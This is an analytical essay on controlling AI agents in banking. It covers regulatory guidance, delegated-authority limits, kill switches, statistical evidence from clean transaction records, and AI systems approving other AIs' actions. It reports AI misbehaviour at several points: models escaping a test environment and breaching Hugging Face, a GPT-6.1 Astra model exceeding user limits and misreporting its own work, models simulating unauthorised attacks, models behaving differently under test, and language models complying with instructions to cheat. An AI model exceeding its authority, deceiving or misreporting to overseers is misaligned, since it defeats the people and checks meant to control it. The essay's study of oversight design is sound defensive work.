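The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. It now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, CNA reported. The FSB said it strengthened the recommendations because of feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

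The final guidance still has 12 practices and still bases the amount of oversight on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable the system is, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

The FSB conceded in its draft that people cannot realistically monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. Triggers can reconcile this with the call for more human oversight, because they let people concentrate on a small number of actions. But a trigger works only if something other than the agent can detect it. If the agent must recognise that a step is risky, it will fail to ask for approval in the cases it has misunderstood. The three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment would not have asked for help either, since they thought the entry was correct. Better triggers are facts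 that a payment system can check, such as the amount, a payee the bank has never paid before, or account details that changed last week.

The most quoted change was the removal of the term "synthetic employees". In June the FSB had suggested that, as a firm used more agents, it could adapt its human resources controls to treat them as such. In October it instead asked firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that what agents do and can do may change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

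The comparison with employees had some merit, because banks already know how to give a new employee an identity and a manager, restrict her access, and remove it when she leaves. A bank might do none of this for agents it treats as ordinary software. The draft's more specific advice, to give each agent its own identifier and only the access it needs, follows the same reasoning.

A bank can infer less from an agent's record than from an employee's. A manager who has watched an employee handle small payments sensibly for a year has some idea how that employee would handle an unusual one, because people who are sensible about one thing tend to be sensible about similar things. There is less reason to assume this of an agent. An employee also remains the same person, but the FSB noted in June that outside suppliers may change the model underneath an AI system without adequate notice. A bank could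 then be relying on the record of a system it no longer uses.

### JPMorgan's objection

The FSB (2026) published responses from bank associations, insurers, AI companies and individuals, among others. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, dated 22 July, was one of the most detailed on agents. The bank accepted that some ways of tracking agents resemble controls on employees, but it wanted firms to concentrate on being able to trace actions, supervise according to risk and hold someone accountable, "rather than framing AI agents as 'synthetic employees'".

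In October the FSB's concern was that agents think differently from people, whereas JPMorgan's was mostly about responsibility. JPMorgan said this should rest with identifiable human owners of the system, its approved use and its material actions. If an agent counts as a kind of employee, a manager may be tempted to blame it for a bad payment, as he might blame a clerk. The FSB had already written in June that people keep ultimate responsibility even when machines do most of the monitoring. The FSB did not attribute the change to any one response, so JPMorgan's influence on it is uncertain.

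### Delegated authority for software

JPMorgan's own proposal is close to a delegation-of-authority schedule. The bank describes agents as able to make decisions under "delegated, scoped authority", and wants banks to ask what action an agent may take, in what circumstances, on whose authority and with what evidence. An ordinary login covers only part of this, because it controls who may enter a system but leaves much of what they do there to their own judgement.

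The bank would also set escalation boundaries, the points at which an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or leave the decision to a person. It would forbid some actions and require one or two human approvals for others. The boundaries would depend on an action's consequences, whether it can be reversed, how sensitive it is and whom it affects outside the bank. This is better than a limit based on amount alone, because a bank can easily undo a mistaken $200,000 transfer between two of a customer's own accounts but may never recover $5,000 wired to a stranger abroad.

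JPMorgan proposes checking an AI agent's permissions when it acts, before the action takes effect. In 2012, the bank's managers could read a breach report and do nothing. Under the proposal, a higher-risk agent's attempt to exceed its authority would fail. The check should sit outside the agent, because if the only barrier is an instruction in the prompt, the bank is relying on the agent to understand and obey it.

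Agents can also pass work to other agents. Suppose a loan officer lets one agent collect a borrower's documents, and that agent sends a second agent a request to update the credit file. JPMorgan would keep records showing who authorised each material action and how the authority passed along the chain. The old rule that nobody can delegate more authority than they hold should apply to agents too. If the first agent can only read the credit file, it should not be able to change it through an agent with wider access.

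The response has limits as evidence. JPMorgan was describing a framework it was still building for more advanced future agents, and it acknowledged that many of these practices were at an early stage and unevenly adopted. It also asked the FSB not to require the same controls for every agent. This is reasonable, since an agent that summarises research needs fewer controls than one that prepares payments. But a bank also benefits from guidance that lets it choose its own controls, and most of JPMorgan's proposals use the phrase "should consider".

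### National guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had already published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in all industries in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and to choose the significant points at which a person must approve the agent's actions. It also covers testing, technical controls and what users need to know. The framework and the FSB's guidance largely agree, but neither gives the numbers a bank would have to put in its schedule.

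Since 2011, US regulators' guidance on model risk has covered how banks should test and challenge models such as those for VaR and credit scores. The regulators revised the guidance in 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI, according to the newsletter *The Diligence Wall* (2026). The revised guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that reads the score and drafts the loan decision. The regulators promised a separate request for information on AI but had not published it by 9 May.

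Despite the exclusion, fair-lending law, credit-reporting law and the standards for outside suppliers still apply to agents, as *The Diligence Wall* points out. Supervisors can also influence banks without a new rule. By June they were pressing banks about human oversight, kill switches for AI systems, and plans for leaving a supplier after a breach, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, who also chairs the FSB committee to which JPMorgan addressed its reply, pointed to existing risk frameworks. Banks can use those frameworks, but each bank has to decide for itself what testing an agent needs before it can handle a payment.

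### The banks' limits on their own agents

In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Several large and mid-sized US banks then set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November. No bank had suffered such an incident, but one source said banks had become more hesitant to adopt the latest models.

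The report relies on unnamed sources, and some of its claims have more support than others. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a fuller version of the Reuters text, gives the number of sources for most of the claims.

| What banks are doing | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems | 4 |
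| Reviewing kill switches, and studying how to detect an agent using an employee's credentials | 4 |
| Restricting agents' own credentials, activities and systems | 2 |
| Isolating test environments from daily operations | 2 |
| Limiting how long an agent can run | 1 |
| Limiting how much work it can do | 1 |
| Testing backup processes in case the bank has to shut an agent down | 1 |

The limits on running time and volume most resemble a trader's limits, but they have the least evidence behind them. It is not known how many banks use them or how long they let an agent run. The limits on access seem better supported, though three sources said that some of these controls already existed and that banks had tested, strengthened or extended them.

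Banks are also keeping passwords, activity records and critical security controls away from agents, partly so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did. Barings lacked this separation. Detecting agents that use employees' logins also matters, because an agent that can use the login of the person who approves its payments could both make and approve a payment, while the log would show two parties.

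A kill switch is hard to use when no one is ready to take over the agent's work. If a bank turns off an agent that processes loan applications, someone has to process them by hand, and the staff who knew how may have moved to other work. Managers will hesitate to stop an agent that is behaving suspiciously if stopping it means closing the loan department for a day. The backup processes that banks are testing for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews may therefore matter as much as the switch.

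A month after the FSB dropped the comparison between AI agents and employees, one source said that banks were treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the banks were copying the controls that restrict employees' access, while the FSB was warning against expecting an agent to think like a colleague.

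### Customers' outside agents

Banks have been stricter with outside agents than with their own. A customer can give an AI assistant her banking password and ask it to cut her monthly expenses. In October, banks including JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were taking steps against outside agents that seemed to do more in accounts than customers had asked for. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue*, which retells a report by Axios, notes that no financial losses had been established. According to Reuters, the banks were blocking outside agents from operating in customers' accounts and making transactions.

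If a customer shares her password with an AI agent, the bank may be unable to tell the two apart, and so can't give the agent a lower limit. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) also connects the restrictions to questions about credentials and permissions. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) discusses several remedies, including a separate digital identity for the agent. The bank could then let the agent read an account but not move money. That would remove the risk of a mistaken payment, though the agent could still leak the customer's financial history.

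Jamie Dimon said on JPMorgan's third-quarter earnings call that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for clients and for JPMorgan. His wording does not rule out agents the bank approves.

Banks also have a commercial reason to stop agents from moving money. Many customers leave cash in accounts that pay little or no interest because moving it is a nuisance, but an agent could move it for them. If a bank holds $100bn in accounts that pay nothing, and agents move a tenth of it elsewhere, borrowing at 4% to replace the $10bn would cost the bank $400m a year.

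This doesn't show that the security concern is a pretext, since the same banks also restricted their own agents, which pose no threat to their deposits. But it is a reason to look at exactly what the banks forbid. A transfer to a verified account in the customer's own name at another bank is among the safer payments an agent could make, and also among the most costly for the bank. If banks eventually let agents pay electricity bills but not make such transfers, security will be a poor explanation for the difference.

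### Which staff controls still work

Controls that physically prevent an action carry over best to AI agents, because they work regardless of what the employee or agent tries to do. Controls that rely on fear of dismissal or on the pace at which people work need more changes.

| Staff control | For an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Separate login with the least access needed | Unchanged |
| Nobody edits the records of their own transactions | Unchanged |
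| Nobody delegates more authority than they hold | Unchanged, but the system must enforce it between agents |
| Cap on a single transaction | Add caps on the total, the number of transactions and running time, across all copies |
| A manager is notified of a breach and decides what to do | The system blocks the action first, because thousands more could follow before the manager reads the report |
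| Four-eyes approval | The approver needs evidence that the agent did not prepare, and enough time to read it |
| Two weeks' leave while a stand-in does the work | Switch the agent off for a period and have people do the work, which also tests the backup |
| Authority belongs to the post | Review it whenever the model, tools or instructions change |
| Deferred bonus, dismissal, prosecution | No direct equivalent, so they can apply only to the people responsible |

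The difference in the last row removes much of what keeps bank employees honest. It also removes some causes of dishonesty, since an agent has no bonus to protect and no colleague to please. Whether this makes agents safer depends on what they pursue instead, and the FSB's warning that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways suggests that banks can't assume it does. The employee who owns the agent may still have a bonus that depends on how much work it completes. The New England loan officers who were paid by volume approved weaker loans, and such a bonus gives the employee a similar reason to ask for higher limits and fewer required approvals.

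### What nobody has measured

There seem to be no public figures on how often bank employees reject an agent's proposals, how many wrong ones they approve, or how often agents reach their limits. There also seem to be no published comparisons of losses before and after a bank introduced a cap on running time. The case for these controls rests on experience with people and on arithmetic like that above. That is a fair basis for adopting them, but it gives little help in choosing between a cap of $250,000 and one of $2.5m.

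Existing surveys measure something else. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a poll of 230 US banking professionals by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, but its headline overstates the result. The poll asked respondents in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared, and 34% chose kill switches while 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. A bank that is least prepared on kill switches can still have a working one, and several respondents may work at the same bank.

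Banks could collect better evidence fairly easily, since an agent's actions leave a more complete record than a clerk's. Besides the usual count of breaches, a bank could record the number of actions its systems blocked, the share of planted errors its approvers caught, and the version of the model running at the time.

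## Can an AI system earn higher limits, and can a second AI check it?

An AI agent can build up a long record much faster than a trader or a loan officer. If a bank's agent makes 100,000 payments a day, it will complete its first 3,000 in about 43 minutes. If those are all correct, somebody will probably suggest raising its limit. Somebody may also suggest that a second AI system approve the larger payments, because no person could read so many.

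### What 3,000 clean transactions prove

The same sum as for the trader with 36 clean months gives the highest failure rate, *p*, that the bank can't rule out at 95% confidence:

(1 – *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.1%

The agent may be far better than this, but there isn't enough evidence in the record to show it. At 100,000 payments a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 100 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the bank needs about 300,000 payments without a failure, which would take three days.

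In general, a clean record must be about three times as long as the average gap between the failures one wants to rule out. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, reports that human drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that they do better.

A loan officer makes too few loans in a year for her results to prove much. An AI agent works faster, so the bank can measure its rate of common errors sooner.

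But the calculation treats each payment as a random draw from all the payments the agent will ever make. Three days in mid-month include no year-end and perhaps no supplier that changes its invoice layout. Failures can also come all at once. An average of 100 a day could mean none for 364 days and 36,500 on the last day of the year. Failures are more likely to come together when a bank runs many copies of one model, since the copies may share a flaw.

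### When the model changes

The bound also depends on the same system making both past and future payments. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a more capable model can be worse at something that matters to a bank.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests found that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done.

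OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company had made its models less likely to stop before finishing a task, but that a model that pushes past obstacles may also exceed a limit.

A bank that judged this model by the tasks it completed would have had good reason to give it more authority, because only the tests of whether it stayed within its authority showed a problem. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and without failure rates outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was. But the company had a commercial reason to release the model, which makes its decision not to release it more credible. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found something similar in GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, which was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The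 Hugging Face breach in July had already shown that agents can go beyond their authority during a test.

Engineers who study self-driving vehicles have worked out how much of its old safety record a system can keep after it is changed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that credit a new version with the old version's safe operation, assuming the change was an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a bank can't assume a new version is better.

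A change of setting can reduce the value of past evidence almost as much. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in one setting count as only about 120 in a new one, even though the new setting is somewhat easier. The ratio depends on the example's cautious assumptions. If the same ratio applied when the payment agent moved to another department, its 3,000 clean payments would count as 360, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 0.8%.

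A model may also behave differently under test, even without a plan to deceive. A language model responds to everything in its input, and an invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" in an almost empty ledger looks unlike real work. If 2,000 of the 3,000 clean payments came from a test system, a cautious bank would count only the other 1,000, which gives a bound of 0.3%. A bank can reduce this problem by hiding its test cases among real payments.

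### Users who stop approving each step

People already give AI agents more freedom as they get used to them. The AI company Anthropic has published data on Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Letting the agent run works well for a draft program, which the user can correct, but badly for a wire transfer, because the money has gone by the time anyone steps in.

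In a text reposted by the blog The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic concluded that people give models less freedom in practice than the models could handle. It attributed users' gradual relaxation of supervision to growing trust, but noted that the product asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may have just been adjusting the settings to their preferences. The data also don't show whether the users who relaxed their supervision had better reason to do so than those who didn't.

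### An AI shopkeeper and its AI manager

In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, which they named Claudius, could look for suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling goods below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models and gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The manager set targets, and its own rules required its approval for all financial decisions.

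| | After the manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Three times as many |
| Store credits | Twice as many |
| Requests to treat customers leniently | Over 100 refused, and about eight times as many approved |

The manager's hundred refusals were only about one in nine of the requests it received. It also allowed more refunds as discounts fell, and refunds cost more. A shop that avoids four $10 discounts but gives one extra $50 refund is $10 worse off. A limit on discounts alone would have made the manager look successful, so the shop needed a limit on all the revenue it gave up.

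The shop did start to make money. Anthropic thought this may have happened despite the manager, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead when a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Written procedures helped more. Anthropic's prompts made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer, and its offers became more realistic. A separate agent that designed merchandise also did well, probably because it had a clearly different job. Claudius never had access to a payment system, so every purchase went through a person.

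Nobody ran the shop with the new models and tools but without the manager, so it is unclear how much difference the manager made. The shop's results are also weak evidence about other businesses. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that its agents do better in simpler operations, and that a café and a retail store had proved messier than vending machines.

### Different models, similar mistakes

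Using a different company's model as the approver can improve the check, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models each answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random.

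Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. Each model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the researchers' formula, three such judges carry about as much independent information as 1.4:

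3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

The correlation also determines how many of one model's errors another will catch. If each is wrong in 8% of cases, both are wrong in:

8% × 8% + 0.56 × 8% × 92% = 4.8%

So the second model catches only about 40% of the first one's errors. The same calculation can be applied to the smaller, freely available models, which were wrong in 34% of cases but whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models.

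| Second judge | Share of the first judge's errors it catches | Share of correct decisions it objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 92% | 8% |
| Another leading model | 40% | 4% |
| A small, weaker model | 55% | 33% |

The weaker model catches more errors, which can happen when a reviewer misses different things from the system it checks. But it also objects to a third of the correct decisions, which would be unworkable at 100,000 payments a day. The weaker model might suit the few payments large enough to justify having a person read every objection.

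These judges compared written responses, and nobody knows whether errors about invoices are as closely related. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. Part of that correlation comes from the events themselves, because any sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens.

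A small experiment comes closer to an approver's job. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. The best pairing still missed more than 40% of the errors. The study has a single author, and the original output of the same-model reviews is missing.

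### An AI check compared with people

An AI approver with blind spots may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic tested this before letting an automated check take over most approvals in Claude Code, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests.

In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, one request for approval contained a clearly dangerous command.

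| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89%) |
| Automated check, where the tester approved | 800 |
| Tester, where the automated check approved | 6 |

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check worked as well late in a session as it did early on.

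People would have added almost nothing to the automated check, since testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through. But if a bank asked people to review only the few cases the check flagged as doubtful, they might well pay more attention than they would after clicking through 50 routine requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than employees. A bank would also need to know how often the check blocks legitimate commands, since a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these objections to explain fully. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

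### People who cheat through an agent

Whoever instructs an agent can also make it dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a one-player die game similar to Weisel and Shalvi's. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the results themselves, and others had a machine report for them. The first experiment had 597 participants. The second let its 801 participants choose whether to delegate, and the results were nearly the same.

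| How the results were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine, with a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By a machine, trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| By a machine, with a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The last figure probably exaggerates the dishonesty, because only people who turned the dial all the way to accuracy counted as honest, and someone who left it near the middle may not have thought of this as lying. Still, people cheated more when they could ask for a result without spelling out the lie that would produce it.

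In a third experiment, Köbis and colleagues passed written instructions to 975 people and to language models, and paid the people to follow them. When told to cheat fully, people complied about 25–40% of the time in the die game and in another game about declaring income for tax. The models complied about 60% of the time in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty did, but usually did not stop it completely.

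The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now, and newer ones may refuse more often. The findings about people should stay valid for longer. A manager who tells an agent to "increase approved loans by 20%" is steering it towards profit, and a bank could require written rules for how the agent may reach such a target.

In an additional experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its earlier die reports, and they preferred the dishonest ones. They were also more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A manager who gives more authority to the agent with the best results may also be choosing a dishonest one without realising it.

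### What is easier and harder to check than with staff

A bank can test an agent more extensively than any employee would tolerate. It can give the agent the same invoice 1,000 times, change one detail and repeat the test, or have a new version process last year's payments before it handles live ones. If the agent makes a mistake, the bank can recreate the exact situation and check whether a correction works.

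Repeating a test adds less evidence than the number of attempts suggests, however. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. With the automated check on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if the repeats always gave the same result, the upper bound would be about 4%.

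Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may also leave more evidence than delegating to a person. But the log has to come from the payment system, because GPT-6.1 Astra's reports on its own work were sometimes wrong.

It is harder to give an AI agent a reason to be careful. Loan officers in China and Argentina rated borrowers more accurately when their careers depended on it. An AI approver has no career, so how careful it is depends on its training and instructions, and therefore on who writes them. If a manager whose bonus depends on payment volume also writes the approver's instructions, the bank has lost its segregation of duties, even if the approver and the model it checks come from different companies.

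### Raising limits on results

One view is that a bank should widen an agent's authority step by step as its results come in. Otherwise, the bank will never learn what the agent can do, and it will pay people to approve thousands of harmless payments with less and less attention. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a version of this policy called confidence bootstrapping. A company first operates a few vehicles under tight restrictions, calculates how long it can expect them to run without failure, and widens their use only as far as that estimate allows.

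For payments, the length of the clean record should grow in proportion to the limit. Suppose that a failed payment loses the whole amount. After 3,000 clean payments with a limit of $1,000, the average loss could be as high as:

0.1% × $1,000 = $1 per payment

If the bank then raises the limit to $100,000, the same record is consistent with average losses of up to $100 per payment. To keep that maximum at $1, the bank would have to wait for 300,000 clean payments.

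The main objection is that the clean payments were all small. Larger ones may involve different suppliers and contracts, and they attract more determined fraudsters. Project Vend had a similar problem. After some months the shop had less trouble, partly because Anthropic's staff had grown tired of trying to trick Claudius. Anthropic then handed it to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found new ways to get things for free.

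Results also reveal little about hidden tail risk. Widening the agent's limits step by step therefore seems reasonable when the bank increases only the number of payments of a kind the agent already makes, but the case for it seems much weaker when the bank increases their size or adds a new kind.

### Asking for more than results

Others would raise a limit only with evidence beyond the system's track record, such as stress tests or an inspection of how the system works. Their best argument is that a good test can create a rare situation instead of waiting for one to occur.

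Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent has a flaw that makes one payment in 10,000 fail. After 3,000 clean payments, the chance is still 43%. If the agent instead passes a test that would expose the flaw nine times out of ten, the chance falls to 9%. The bank would need about 23,000 clean payments to bring the chance that low.

The starting figure of 50% matters too. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing it on how many similar systems that passed the same checks later proved free of faults. Banks have hardly any such data for AI agents, so for now they would have to guess the figure.

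Testers can also estimate the risk of behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each request in a set was to produce a dangerous response. The highest probability rose predictably as the number of requests grew, so the researchers could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

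Testers find only the problems they think to look for. A risk team that tests an agent with false invoices won't learn how it handles a request to fix the price of onions. A model can also pass every test if it behaves differently during testing than in use. A bank can inspect an agent's instructions and permissions, but researchers can't yet read a large model's inner workings well enough to guarantee that it will refuse a particular payment.

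These are reasons to distrust a passed test more than a failed one. OpenAI's tests gave the company enough reason to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, even though they could not have proved that the model was safe.

### Fixed caps on irreversible actions

Some actions could stay off limits whatever the agent's record, such as sending a large sum to a new payee abroad or deleting the bank's only copy of a ledger. The bank then wouldn't have to estimate how often the agent fails at them. If an agent can't send more than $50,000 a day to new payees, the most the bank can lose on those payments in a day is $50,000, whether the agent's failure rate is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. Claude Code works partly this way. Its automated check should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to run the command herself or leave the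 automatic mode.

A fixed cap costs money every day, and the loss it guards against may never happen. It also leaves the most dangerous decisions to people, who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. The cap gives no protection if the person approves whatever the agent sends.

That is a serious objection to letting people approve requests above a cap by clicking an ordinary button. But people seem to look harder at some requests than at others. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but they also come up less often and deserve more thought. A bank could send its approvers only a few irreversible payments a day and have them confirm the details with the payee by phone.

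The bank can also make more payments reversible. If it holds every large payment to a new payee for 24 hours, it can cancel a mistaken one that someone notices the next morning. The agent could then have a higher limit on those payments than on ones sent immediately.
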